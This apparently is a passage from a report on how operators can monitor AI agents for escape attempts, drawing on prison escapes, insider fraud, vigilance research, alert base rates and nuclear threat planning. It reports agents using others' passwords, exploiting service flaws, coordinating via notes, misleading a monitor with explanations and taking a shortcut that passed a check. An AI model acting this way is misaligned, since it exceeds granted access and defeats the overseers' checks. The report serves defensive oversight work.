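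The concept is hard to apply because, to the team involved, sensible learning looks much the same as slipping standards. Some rules really are too strict, and people find that out through experience. One practical difference is whether the team, when it relaxed the rule, wrote down what would make it reverse the decision. NASA's engineers started with a standard of no damage, and each time they revised it, they accepted whatever damage had occurred most recently.

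### Insiders whom nobody was looking for

Employees who abuse their access resemble agents more closely than prisoners do, because prisoners are known to want to leave, while an organisation gives employees their access and generally expects them to behave. Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan collected cases of such abuse in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), written with nuclear facilities in mind. Their first lesson is not to assume that serious insider problems are "NIMO", short for "not in my organisation". In one case, two bodyguards of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi shot her dead in 1984, after officials had warned of the danger within her guard. Bunn and Sagan also advise organisations not to expect staff to read warning signs correctly or follow security rules.

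Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for the Soviet Union and then Russia, with long breaks, from 1979 until his arrest in 2001. The Justice Department's inspector general reviewed the case in 2003 and found that Hanssen had lasted because the FBI's internal security was weak, not because he was a master spy. The FBI never made him take a lie-detector test. He searched its case database for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him. The system could record such searches, but nobody routinely reviewed them.

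The FBI knew from strong evidence that a spy was giving away secrets, but it looked for him mainly in the CIA and spent years investigating an innocent CIA officer. Even with that evidence, the FBI fell into "not in my organisation" thinking and did not take seriously enough the possibility that the spy was one of its own.

### Why the latest years look cleanest

Hanssen's 22 years are extreme, but long delays in catching insiders are common. In a 2012 study, CERT, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, and the US Secret Service examined 80 fraud cases in the financial sector. On average, about 32 months passed between the start of an insider's fraud and its discovery. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' 2024 *Report to the Nations* covered 1,921 cases of fraud by employees, managers and owners, which lasted a median of 12 months. Tips exposed 43% of the cases, far more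 than any kind of audit did.

A delay like that bends the recent end of any record. Suppose that ten frauds start in a large organisation every year, spread evenly, and that each undiscovered fraud has the same chance of coming to light every month. With a median delay of 12 months, the share discovered after *t* years is

*1 − 2⁻ᵗ*

Averaging this over each year's frauds gives the number the organisation would know about today. The last column repeats the calculation for an average delay of 32 months.

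| Year in which the frauds began | Frauds begun | Known today, median delay of 12 months | Known today, average delay of 32 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years ago | 10 | 9.5 | 8.1 |
| Four years ago | 10 | 9.1 | 7.3 |
| Three years ago | 10 | 8.2 | 6.1 |
| Two years ago | 10 | 6.4 | 4.3 |
| The past year | 10 | 2.8 | 1.7 |

A chart of known cases would show a fall of 70 to 80% over five years although nothing had changed, and a manager might well credit the fall to a new training programme.

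In a smaller organisation, delayed discovery can leave the record empty. If one fraud begins every two years on average and the organisation discovers each one immediately, it has a 37% chance of a clean two-year period. With a median delay of 12 months, the chance that the past two years look clean is 63%, and with the longer delay it is 74%.

Both surveys understate the delay, because they include only frauds that someone eventually found. With agents' attempts, by contrast, the delay depends mostly on when someone rereads the logs, as it did with Anthropic's January incident. An operator can shorten the delay by rereading old runs on a schedule. Until it does, it should treat counts for the latest months as incomplete when it draws a trend.

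### What inquiries into failures cannot show

Every case so far comes from an organisation where something went wrong. Inquiries found lapsed checks at Clinton, Whitemoor and Parkhurst, but nobody holds an inquiry when officers sleep through the night shift and no one escapes. Bunn and Sagan's guide has the same limitation, as its title, "A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats", shows.

In an invented example, 40 of 100 prisons have lax checks and a 2% chance each of a serious escape per year, while the other 60 have strict checks and a 0.2% chance. Over ten years, an average of about 8.5 prisons will have an escape. Investigators will find lax checks in 86% of those and may conclude that laxity leads to escapes, which is true here. But 82% of the lax prisons will have had no escape. Lax prisons make up 36% of those with clean records and 40% of all prisons, so a clean ten-year record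 is almost no help in judging whether a prison's officers do their counts.

There is some evidence about lax prisons without escapes, but not much. In 2018 New York's Inspector General reported on surprise visits to four state prisons, prompted by an improper relationship between an employee and a prisoner rather than by an escape. Buffalo Toronto Public Media's *Inspector General finds persistent security lapses at Clinton-Dannemora, other state prisons* (2018) describes mattresses, alarm clocks and a hammock where officers slept at two of the prisons, including Clinton. This was two or three years after the most embarrassing escape in the state's modern history, and after the introduction of new cameras and more thorough cell inspections. An investigator chose the four prisons, so they are not a random sample, but the visits show that checks can lapse for some time without an escape, and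 that a scandal does not fix the problem for long.

A British ministerial answer in Hansard (1996) put escapes in 1995–96 at 59% below 1994–95 and 79% below 1992–93. Escapes had therefore roughly halved by 1994–95, the year of the Whitemoor and Parkhurst escapes. The total was falling quickly while the most secure prisons in the country were failing. A letter to the Home Office during the row over Learmont's report, printed in The Independent, conceded that the falling number of escapes did not reflect the significance of the two cases.

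The same figures give some support for tighter checking. Escapes fell by about 28% a year before the two inquiries and by 59% in the year after, when the service had strengthened its security audits. But many other things changed at the same time, including a large cut in temporary releases and the addition of more fences and alarms, so we can't attribute the whole fall to the audits.

The fraud examiners' 2024 *Report to the Nations* offers a more direct comparison. Frauds lasted roughly half as long at organisations that carried out surprise audits as at those that did not. Organisations that run surprise audits probably differ in other ways, and the survey again counts only frauds that came to light, but the result is consistent with the earlier evidence.

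The inquiries are good evidence that checks can lapse while the record stays clean. They are weak evidence that a clean record causes the lapse, and no evidence of how often lapsed checks lead to disaster. The US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General now inspects federal prisons unannounced, and had inspected 14 by late 2025. An organisation that wants to know the state of its own checks should do the same, because unannounced inspections don't depend on an escape having happened.

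### How far the comparison with agents goes

A prison sooner or later discovers a successful escape because the prisoner is missing, but an operator of AI agents may not notice that an agent has copied a password, since the original stays where it was. A prison's record of no successful escapes is therefore fairly reliable, even if it proves little about the checks, whereas an operator with the same record can't be sure that no escape has succeeded. The operator also lacks tips, which uncover more fraud cases than any other source, unless outsiders complain or staff happen to see something odd.

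In other respects the operator is better off. Nobody can now recount the prisoners at Clinton on a night in March 2015, but the operator can replay a past task and, if it has kept the log, reread the run as often as it likes. An automated monitor also does not fall asleep, fear for its family or run errands for those it watches, as officers at Whitemoor did when they collected steaks for prisoners.

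That removes some of the ways prison checks failed, though people still choose what the monitor covers, set its thresholds, grant exemptions and answer its alerts, so lapses are likely to move to those tasks. OpenAI's monitor was running in the spring of 2026, but there was a gap in what it covered. People who still read logs themselves may also stop noticing what is in them, even when they are trying.

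The comparison between prisoners and AI agents is weakest on motive. Matt and Sweat planned for months and exploited particular people's weaknesses, whereas most known attempts by agents look more like shortcuts to finishing a task. Lapsed checks matter in either case, but a patient opponent will look for a lapse, while an overeager agent has to come across it by chance. An operator with poor checks may therefore go longer without harm than a prison would, and have more time to get used to those checks.

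### Signs that checks have lapsed

An auditor can look for the following signs without waiting for an incident.

| Sign | Where it appeared | What to look for with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Records too regular to be true | Clinton's night counts | Reviews closed within seconds, identical comments, no gaps on days when the system was down |
| A temporary exception with no end date | Whitemoor's suspended searches | Muted alerts and exempted tools that have no owner or expiry date |
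| Warnings that went up and did not come back | Parkhurst's requests for sensors | Old tickets asking for monitoring that nobody has approved or refused |
| Places nobody visits | Clinton's tunnels and catwalks | Test environments with no alerts and no inspections |
| Assurances without evidence | The assurance that Parkhurst had carried out every recommendation | "Done" in a tracker, with no test result attached |
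| Inspectors who come from the group they inspect | New York's internal investigators | The team that ships the agent also closes its alerts |
| Logs that nobody reads | The FBI's case database | Audit trails that no person or program has opened for months |
| Equipment that fails on the day | Parkhurst's radios and torches | Monitors that return errors, or alerts that go to someone who has left |

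Most organisations will show a few of these signs, and nobody has measured how well any of them predicts trouble, so they are only reasons to look closer. The quickest way to do that is to check that a random sample of recorded inspections took place, for example by comparing when a reviewer signed off a run with the system's record of who opened the log and when. If one inspection in ten is fake, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one. The auditor should draw the sample without notice and without involving the reviewers' manager.

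## Keeping human reviewers attentive when almost nothing is wrong

A reviewer can read an entire log and still miss the escape attempt it contains. Psychologists have studied such misses since the Second World War and distinguish three causes: attention falls during long periods of monitoring, people overlook targets more often when targets are rare, and people check less carefully when a machine they rely on is usually right. An operator whose agents almost never misbehave faces all three problems at once, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

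### Long watches, rare targets and reliable machines

In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth described a test of attention over time. Observers spent two hours watching a clock pointer move round a blank dial, one small step a second. About 12 times every half-hour it jumped twice the usual distance, and they pressed a key whenever they noticed. They missed about 15% of these double jumps in the first half-hour and a little over a quarter in each later one. The miss rate rose by 10 to 13 percentage points, nearly all of it by the second half-hour, and then levelled off. A blog post on coding agents, *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), calls this a steep decline, which overstates the change.

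About one movement in 150 was a double jump, so Mackworth's signals were common compared with most guesses about escape attempts. Rarity itself also makes people miss more. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures of everyday objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

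Wolfe and colleagues later found that when targets are rare, people can still tell them from clutter, but they want more evidence before answering yes and give up looking sooner. They therefore miss more targets and raise fewer false alarms. This would be sensible if both errors did equal harm, but a missed escape attempt can do far more harm than a false alarm that wastes five minutes.

Fleck and Mitroff suggested a simpler explanation in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007). They suspected that people were pressing "no" out of habit and noticing their mistake a moment later. When they let people correct their last answer, most of the extra misses disappeared. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) then used harder pictures that resembled X-rayed luggage, and people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct their answers. An agent's log is probably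 more like the luggage pictures, so an undo button on approvals would catch few mistakes other than accidental clicks.

The effect also appears in professionals. Wolfe and colleagues (2013) tested 125 newly trained airport screeners on simulated bags. The screeners found a larger share of the threats when half the bags contained one than when at most 5% did.

Over-reliance on automation is a different problem, because the person has other work to attend to. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, volunteers in a flight simulation did two jobs by hand while also checking for failures in an automated system that monitored the engine gauges. They noticed about a third of the failures when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when it kept switching between high and low. Volunteers who only had to monitor the system did well. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this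 and later research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and concluded that complacency arises when other tasks compete for attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not cure it.

People may also assume that nothing is wrong when an automated system gives no warning. In a 1999 flight-simulation study by Skitka and colleagues, summarised in *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp*, people with an automated warning aid missed 41% of the events that the aid failed to report, while people without any aid missed 3%.

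Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) connect this research with AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They start from Lisanne Bainbridge's "irony of automation" (1983), the idea that the more a system does by itself, the less its human operator practices the skills needed to step in. They argue that supervising agents therefore makes people worse at supervising them. The paper is a position paper, and most of its evidence on lost skills comes from uses of automation and AI other than agents.

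### Almost every alert is false

An automated monitor saves people from reading every run, but they still have to review its alerts, and in most deployments nearly all of those will be false. Stefan Axelsson showed this for computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from attacks. Even if a detector caught every attack record and wrongly flagged only one in 100,000 harmless records, about a third of its alerts would be false.

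For agents, let *p* be the base rate, *d* the monitor's detection probability and *f* the share of clean runs that it wrongly flags. Then

*share of alerts that are real = p × d ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)*

Suppose one run in 100,000 contains an escape attempt, and the monitor catches 90% of attempts and wrongly flags 1% of clean runs. In 100,000 runs, it would raise an average of 0.9 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so about one alert in 1,100 would be real. At 10,000 runs a week, the imaginary operator's reviewers would read about 100 alerts a week and see a real one about every 11 weeks. If each alert takes five minutes, they would spend about 93 hours reviewing alerts for each real one.

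| Clean runs wrongly flagged | False alerts per 10,000 runs | Real alerts if 1 run in 1,000 has an attempt | Real alerts if 1 run in 100,000 has an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 1 in 12 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 112 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 9 in 10 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 99 in 100 | 1 in 2 |

Even a monitor that caught every attempt would hardly raise the share of alerts that are real. With a 1% false-alarm rate, that share would be one in 1,000. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would make real alerts ten times as common in the queue.

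Many published false-alarm rates are for single actions, so they can understate how often a whole run is flagged. Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions. If a run sends it 20 actions and its errors are independent, 7.7% of clean runs will contain at least one false alarm. If one run in 100,000 contains a real attempt, and the classifier misses 17% of them, as it did with real overeager actions in Anthropic's test, about one flagged run in 9,300 would contain a real attempt. The 7.7% is a rough estimate, but it seems about right, since Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto since mid-May 2026. Some of those blocks were presumably justified.

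Reviewers of this queue have a harder task than the people in Wolfe's study, because targets appear in about 0.1% of cases instead of 1%. If reviewers recognise 70% of the real alerts, as people did at 1%, the monitor and the reviewers together detect 63% of attempts. If they recognise only 5%, the two together detect 4.5%. By the rule of three, a clean record with every run checked by the same monitor is compatible with up to about five attempts in the first case and 67 in the second.

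False alarms also train people to dismiss warnings out of habit. Operators of the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine of the 1980s, saw so many harmless fault pauses that pressing a key to continue became automatic. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* describes how they kept pressing it when the fault was serious. Six patients received massive overdoses, and three of them died.

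### What approval data from coding agents can show

Anthropic's engineering account of auto mode reports that Claude Code users approve 93% of requests, compared with the 97% the company reported in August 2026. The account attributes the high rate to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Neither figure is evidence of fatigue by itself. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts, and a reviewer who never looked would approve 100%. Users' settings are better evidence. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of these users had rules broad enough to let through almost anything.

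Automatic approval also becomes more common with experience, rising from about 20% of sessions to over 40% in Anthropic's study of February 2026. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that interruptions rose over the same range of experience, from about 5% of the agent's turns to about 9%. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how users oversee the agent. It adds, in text reposted as The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that manual approval was the default at the time, so some of the rise in automatic approval may only reflect users taking time to change the setting.

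Good evidence suggests that reviewing an agent's plans, rather than each of its actions, is an efficient way to supervise it. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them but only 3% of individual permission requests, so they do exercise judgement when a question seems worth their attention. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions and finds that people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Users who know their subject well set off about 12 actions with each instruction, compared with five for novices, and their sessions succeed more often.

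Reading everything is also close to impossible. In that study, the agent wrote about 2,400 words per turn and a typical session had about four turns, which would take about 40 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) estimate in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical staff there would need half their working week to read all their agents' output. Employees have instead turned to building tools that make the agents' work easier to see.

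Rising approval rates may mean that reviewers are paying less attention. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 repeat reviewers through 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects over seven months. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient in general.

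Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this best, because reviewers whose trust was better informed should have kept inspecting as closely as before. But the number of comments is a poor measure of how closely reviewers inspect. Better code gives a careful reviewer less to comment on, and the code may have improved, since all four main agents received updates during the period. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality and say they cannot rule this out.

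In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants said they checked more when the stakes were higher and less when they were short of time or confident in the AI. Others said they kept approving actions and asking for fixes while checking only whether the final result worked. Some noticed only later that they had stopped checking. How much someone interacts with an agent is therefore a weak sign of how carefully they are supervising it.

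Both accounts are probably true, because users are watching for problems other than escape attempts. According to The Decoder's summary, the main reasons people gave for interrupting were to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). None of the listed reasons was that the agent had exceeded its permissions. Escape attempts also tend to happen in the part of the work that people hand over. A user might reject a bad plan for fixing a login error, approve a better one, and never see that the agent used someone else's password to carry it out.

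*The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. It describes a test in which an agent had to compare the movement of fruit flies with a light on and off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to be typical, so the result fell within the permitted error and the agent passed. Scientists discovered the shortcut only when they went back over how the agent had reached its answer.

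If an agent gets past a limit to finish its task and produces exactly the result its user wanted, checking the output will not reveal the breach. The full record may be too long to help a busy user. Passi and Singh cite a case in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, leaving a 7,230-word log, to answer a simple question about the birthplaces of American presidents. They also argue that a reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because its failures come after a long period in which checking found nothing. Work from one laboratory is limited support for that claim, and Passi also co-wrote the paper with Mitchell and Ghosh, but the experiments on complacency support the same conclusion.

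### Does detection fall as people go on supervising an agent?

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, who refused 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands overall. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this decline comes from comparing different people. Testers who had clicked through 50 prompts may have been faster or less careful from the start. The study also can't separate the effects of tiredness, growing trust in the agent, and seeing dozens of harmless prompts in a row.

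The testers' low starting level matters more than their later decline. Mackworth's observers caught about 85% of signals when fresh, while Anthropic's testers caught 17%. Even if fading attention caused the whole drop from 17% to 5%, most of the failure was present from the start. The testers were busy with another task, which is when Parasuraman and Manzey would expect complacency, and many may not have understood the command or known that refusing dangerous commands was part of their job.

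*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, measured how far experts defer to an agent. Fifty specialists analysed data with a coding agent. On each of four choices, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the specialists chose that option 86% of the time. Neither option was wrong, so this deference was not a failure to spot an error. When the specialists explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. If an operator asks reviewers to write down why they closed an alert, they may therefore repeat the agent's justification.

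Nobody seems to have run an experiment in which trained reviewers read agents' logs for weeks, escape attempts are very rare, and the researchers know where every attempt is. Such an experiment would settle for an operator whether reviewers stay attentive under these conditions.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Reducing false alerts has the strongest case, because it saves reviewers time and makes real alerts a larger share of those that remain. But it usually removes some real alerts too. The slower second step of Anthropic's classifier removes most of its false alarms, but raises the share of real overeager actions it misses from 6.6% to 17%. If people had to read every alert, the second step would still improve overall detection if it made them at least about 13% more likely to recognise a real one, because the classifier would flag 83% of overeager actions instead of 93.4% (93.4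 ÷ 83 ≈ 1.13). That seems likely with about 21 times fewer false alarms to read, though nobody has measured it.

An operator can also send reviewers fewer alerts. It can group alerts by run, so that one confused agent produces one item instead of 30. It can also hold back isolated alerts. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. That rule suits an overeager agent that keeps trying, but a reviewer would never see the alert from an agent that succeeds on its second try. The operator should therefore still log isolated blocks and have someone look through them from time to time.

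The content of an alert matters too. In the biology laboratory, the lead researcher checked one analysis by plotting the positions of a fly's left and right front legs. A walking fly's legs alternate, so lines that didn't alternate would reveal an error. A reviewer could use a similarly quick check, such as comparing the systems an agent contacted with those its task required. Such checks miss some errors. For example, the researcher's plots would still have looked plausible if every label had been shifted by one video frame.

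Showing reviewers the agent's actions before its explanation probably also helps. Mitchell and colleagues note that people agree with an AI system's decision more often when they see it before making their own. In the Mythos 5 incident, the agent's explanations misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors.

Older evidence supports rotating reviewers. When Mackworth's observers alternated half-hour spells of work with half-hour rests, their detection did not decline. Yu and colleagues recommend rotation for reviewers of agents' code, and Mitchell and colleagues also propose rotation policies, but neither group tested them. Rotation only counters the decline in detection over time. Judging by Anthropic's testers, replacing each reviewer before fatigue set in would raise detection of attempts from 5% to 17% at best. Rotation can also do harm if it moves reviewers on before they learn what normal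 logs look like.

Short practice sessions can help reviewers keep catching problems that are rare. In laboratory experiments, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) gave people brief sessions in which targets were common and every answer received feedback. When targets became rare again and the feedback stopped, people remained more willing to report one. The 2013 study tried this with the airport screeners, who searched three sets of bags in which threats were rare, then one in which half the bags contained a threat and they learned whether each answer was right, then another in which threats were rare. They found more threats in the final set than in the first three. Part of the gain may have come from having had more practice by then, and the experiment did not show how long the gain would last.

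A version for agents' logs is easy to try. Before starting on the live queue, a reviewer could spend ten minutes on 20 short extracts, half of them containing escape attempts, and see the right answer after each. An operator that has observed no attempts can adapt published incidents and precursors seen in its own agents. Reviewers will probably raise more false alarms afterwards, because this kind of practice mostly makes people more willing to say they see a target. Unlike the fake threats that airports insert into live screening, these sessions are announced, so they do not measure how reviewers perform in ordinary work.

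The operator with 100 alerts a week would have time for both rotation and practice. Twenty alerts a day at five minutes each take 100 minutes, which two people could share in alternating half-hour spells. Ten minutes of practice each would bring the total to two hours of staff time a day.

Automated first review avoids fatigue. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), a study of how language models respond to rare faults, points out that the human decline in vigilance comes from attention and physiology and has no obvious counterpart in a language model. The flat line for Anthropic's classifier is consistent with this. Results from real use also favour the classifier. Among sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.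 But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Tests by others have given mixed results. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with artificial misbehaviour and helped Anthropic strengthen it, which reduced the miss rate from 12% to 7%. But Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that when an earlier version was stress-tested with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, 81% of the actions that should have been blocked got through. Many were file edits inside the project, which the classifier does not check. AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

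As the first review improves, its human supervisors become more like Parasuraman's volunteers, who stopped noticing the failures of a system that had always seemed dependable. People can still help if the operator chooses their questions well. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The person who set the task can often say in seconds whether they did. Anthropic also advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and these are few enough to read with care.

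## Setting the amount of monitoring without a base rate

An operator has to decide how many runs to inspect and how soon. It doesn't know the base rate of escape attempts, and it can't use its count of past attempts to decide. But it can estimate what an inspection costs, what an agent could damage and how quickly, and what anyone stands to gain from an attempt. It can use each of these estimates to set the level of monitoring.

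### Weighing possible losses against the cost of inspection

Inspecting a run makes financial sense when it costs less than the loss it is likely to prevent. The operator can use its upper bound in place of the unknown base rate, and keep inspecting as long as

*upper bound × loss per attempt × detection probability > cost of inspecting one run*

Here the detection probability has to mean the chance that someone catches an attempt in time and stops it. OpenAI's detections in May and June 2026 would count as misses, because the agents carried on.

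Suppose an automated monitor costs 5 cents a run, an attempt costs the operator $10 million, and the monitor catches half of all attempts in time. The break-even base rate is

*0.05 ÷ (10,000,000 × 0.5) = 1 in 100 million*

By the rule of three, it would take 300 million effective inspections with no escape attempt found to justify stopping. Inspecting all 10,000 runs a week would take over 1,100 years to reach that number, at $26,000 a year.

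The answer depends heavily on the assumed loss:

| Average loss per attempt | Break-even base rate | Clean effective inspections needed to justify stopping | Time needed if the operator inspects every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 days |
| $10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 14 months |
| $1 million | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 115 years |
| $10 million | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 1,150 years |
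| $1 billion | 1 in 10 billion | 30 billion | 115,000 years |

The loss in this table is an average over all attempts, most of which do little harm. If one attempt in 1,000 leads to a $10 million loss and the others cost nothing, the average is $10,000, and 14 months without an observed attempt could justify stopping monitoring.

Anyone can justify any amount of monitoring by guessing a large enough loss, so an alternative is to calculate how large the average loss would have to be for an inspection to pay for itself. The operator's audit gave an upper bound of one attempt in 5,300 coding runs. At that rate, a 5-cent inspection pays for itself if the average attempt costs more than about $530. The threshold rises to $1,600 under Laplace's estimate of one in 16,000, and to $100,000 under the confident manager's estimate of one in a million. People who can't agree on the cost of a disaster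 may still agree on whether the average attempt would cost more than $1,600.

Having a person spend five minutes on each log costs $5 a run at $60 an hour. By the same calculation, this is worth paying only if the average attempt costs more than $53,000, so it is hard to justify for agents that edit files in a test folder. False alarms also add to the cost of the automated monitor. If 1% of clean runs raise one and each takes a person five minutes to check, they add 5 cents a run, which brings the monitor's cost to 10 cents a run.

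Very large losses are usually visible without inspection, which gives the operator another check. Suppose a year of 520,000 runs, hardly any of them inspected, has produced no $10 million loss. By the rule of three, such losses occur in at most one run in 173,000, so they cost at most $58 a run on average, and a monitor that prevents half of them is worth at most $29 a run. This limit rules out some extravagant budgets. It is much less useful for a possible $1 billion loss, where it rises to about $2,900 a run and the answer still depends on the guess. The check doesn't cover losses that stay hidden, such as a stolen password that nobody has used yet.

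So the objection is right about the largest losses. For these, the operator should require a written account of how the loss would happen, naming the system, the credential and the steps an agent would take. The calculation should leave out any loss for which nobody can write such an account. For the rest, removing the credential may be cheaper than watching for its misuse, but the formula omits that option because it compares inspection only with doing nothing.

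### Planning for what agents could do

Nuclear regulators also plan for attacks that are too rare to give a base rate and could do too much damage for an average loss to be a useful guide. Many of them use a *design basis threat*, a description of the attackers that a site must be able to defeat, including their number, weapons and skills. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), an audit for the US Congress, reports that officials knew of no specific plan to attack an American nuclear plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) still required every plant to prepare for an attack.

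The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, also advises governments on protecting it from thieves and saboteurs. The procedure in the IAEA's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* has five tasks:

1. Screen the known threats for those that could cause unacceptable harm.
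2. Group them into types, and describe what each type can do.
3. Adjust the descriptions for policy reasons, such as cost or a wish to be cautious.
4. Tailor them to the particular site.
5. Consult those affected, and have one authority make the final decision.

Several of the rules for these tasks suit an operator that has recorded no escape attempts. Credible capabilities count even if nobody has demonstrated them. Assessors should be cautious about excluding a highly capable adversary just because it seems to lack a motive. They should also ignore existing defences when judging what an adversary could do. Otherwise they might leave a threat off the list because a fence already stops it, and the site's owner might later remove the fence because the threat isn't listed. A manager who cuts monitoring because no agent has got past it makes the same mistake.

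The description should still be realistic. The IAEA advises against combining the most extreme features of different adversaries into a single adversary that could not exist. It also allows governments to take responsibility for threats that a site doesn't have the means to counter.

The result might be a single page stating that the operator's agents can find an unknown flaw in a shared service, use any password they can read, leave notes for one another and keep going for several days. Agents did all of these things at OpenAI in July 2026. The operator then asks whether its monitoring would catch such agents before they did serious harm. A monitor that the agents could switch off would fail this test. That worry is realistic, since Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents could read 956 stored secrets, including sensor credentials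 for the company's security monitoring tool.

The IAEA suggests a review every 12 to 18 months, or sooner after a significant change. That is too slow for agents, so the operator would do better to review its page whenever it adopts a new model or gives agents a new tool.

The main objection is that somebody has to decide what goes on the list, and defences cost money. When the NRC revised its design basis threat in 2003, its staff dropped certain weapons from their draft after the industry objected. NRC officials told GAO that these changes came from further analysis of intelligence. The commissioners then removed two more weapons that the staff thought attackers could plausibly use, on the grounds that a private security force could not reasonably be expected to defend against them. GAO found the process generally logical, but criticised the commissioners for having no explicit criteria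 for what was reasonable.

The NRC's standard has also partly followed events. The commission added vehicle bombs to it after two incidents in 1993, and a larger attacking force after September 2001. *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026) argues that the commission has undone nearly all of its later improvements under pressure from industry and the Trump administration. Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, and has long criticised the NRC, but some of the evidence is specific. By 1998, mock attackers had succeeded at 27 of the 57 plants they tested, even though the owners had strengthened security in advance. The NRC closed the testing programme that summer, then reinstated it after staff protests reached the press. In April 2026 it decided that by 2028 plants would run their own mock attacks while its inspectors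 observed.

A design basis threat can therefore shrink during periods without incidents, much as a monitoring budget does. To guard against this, the operator can put someone outside the product team in charge of the page that describes the threat, and require a written reason for every deletion.

### How soon a check has to come

To decide how often to check an agent, the operator needs to know both its capabilities and how quickly it could turn access into harm. The IAEA's inspections of civilian nuclear material offer a model. They depend on *conversion time*, the time a country would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb.

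In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022) explains that its standard inspection criteria assume that a country may already have everything it needs for the conversion. When the agency maps the routes by which a country could obtain material for a bomb, it makes no judgement about whether the country intends to follow one. The 2001 edition of the glossary, in which the IAEA listed its goals for timely detection, shows how the two sets of times compare:

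| Material | Estimated conversion time | Detection goal in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Unirradiated compounds of these | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

None of these intervals depends on how many diversions the agency has found. The agency may allow longer intervals in a country where it has concluded that everything has been declared, but it needs wider access than usual to reach that conclusion. The IAEA sought such access in the 1990s, after hidden nuclear activities were discovered in some countries with full inspection agreements. Like OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents, the earlier inspections had concentrated on places the inspectors already knew about.

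Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, accepts the shortest conversion time as reasonable. In 1945 the Los Alamos laboratory probably made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. But a detection goal of one month allows a country to finish before anyone notices, and even ten days leaves no time for diplomacy. Cochran also reports that limited resources and resistance from member countries kept actual inspections less frequent than the goals. The main practical objection to the method is that it ignores cost, so it can produce a standard that nobody meets.

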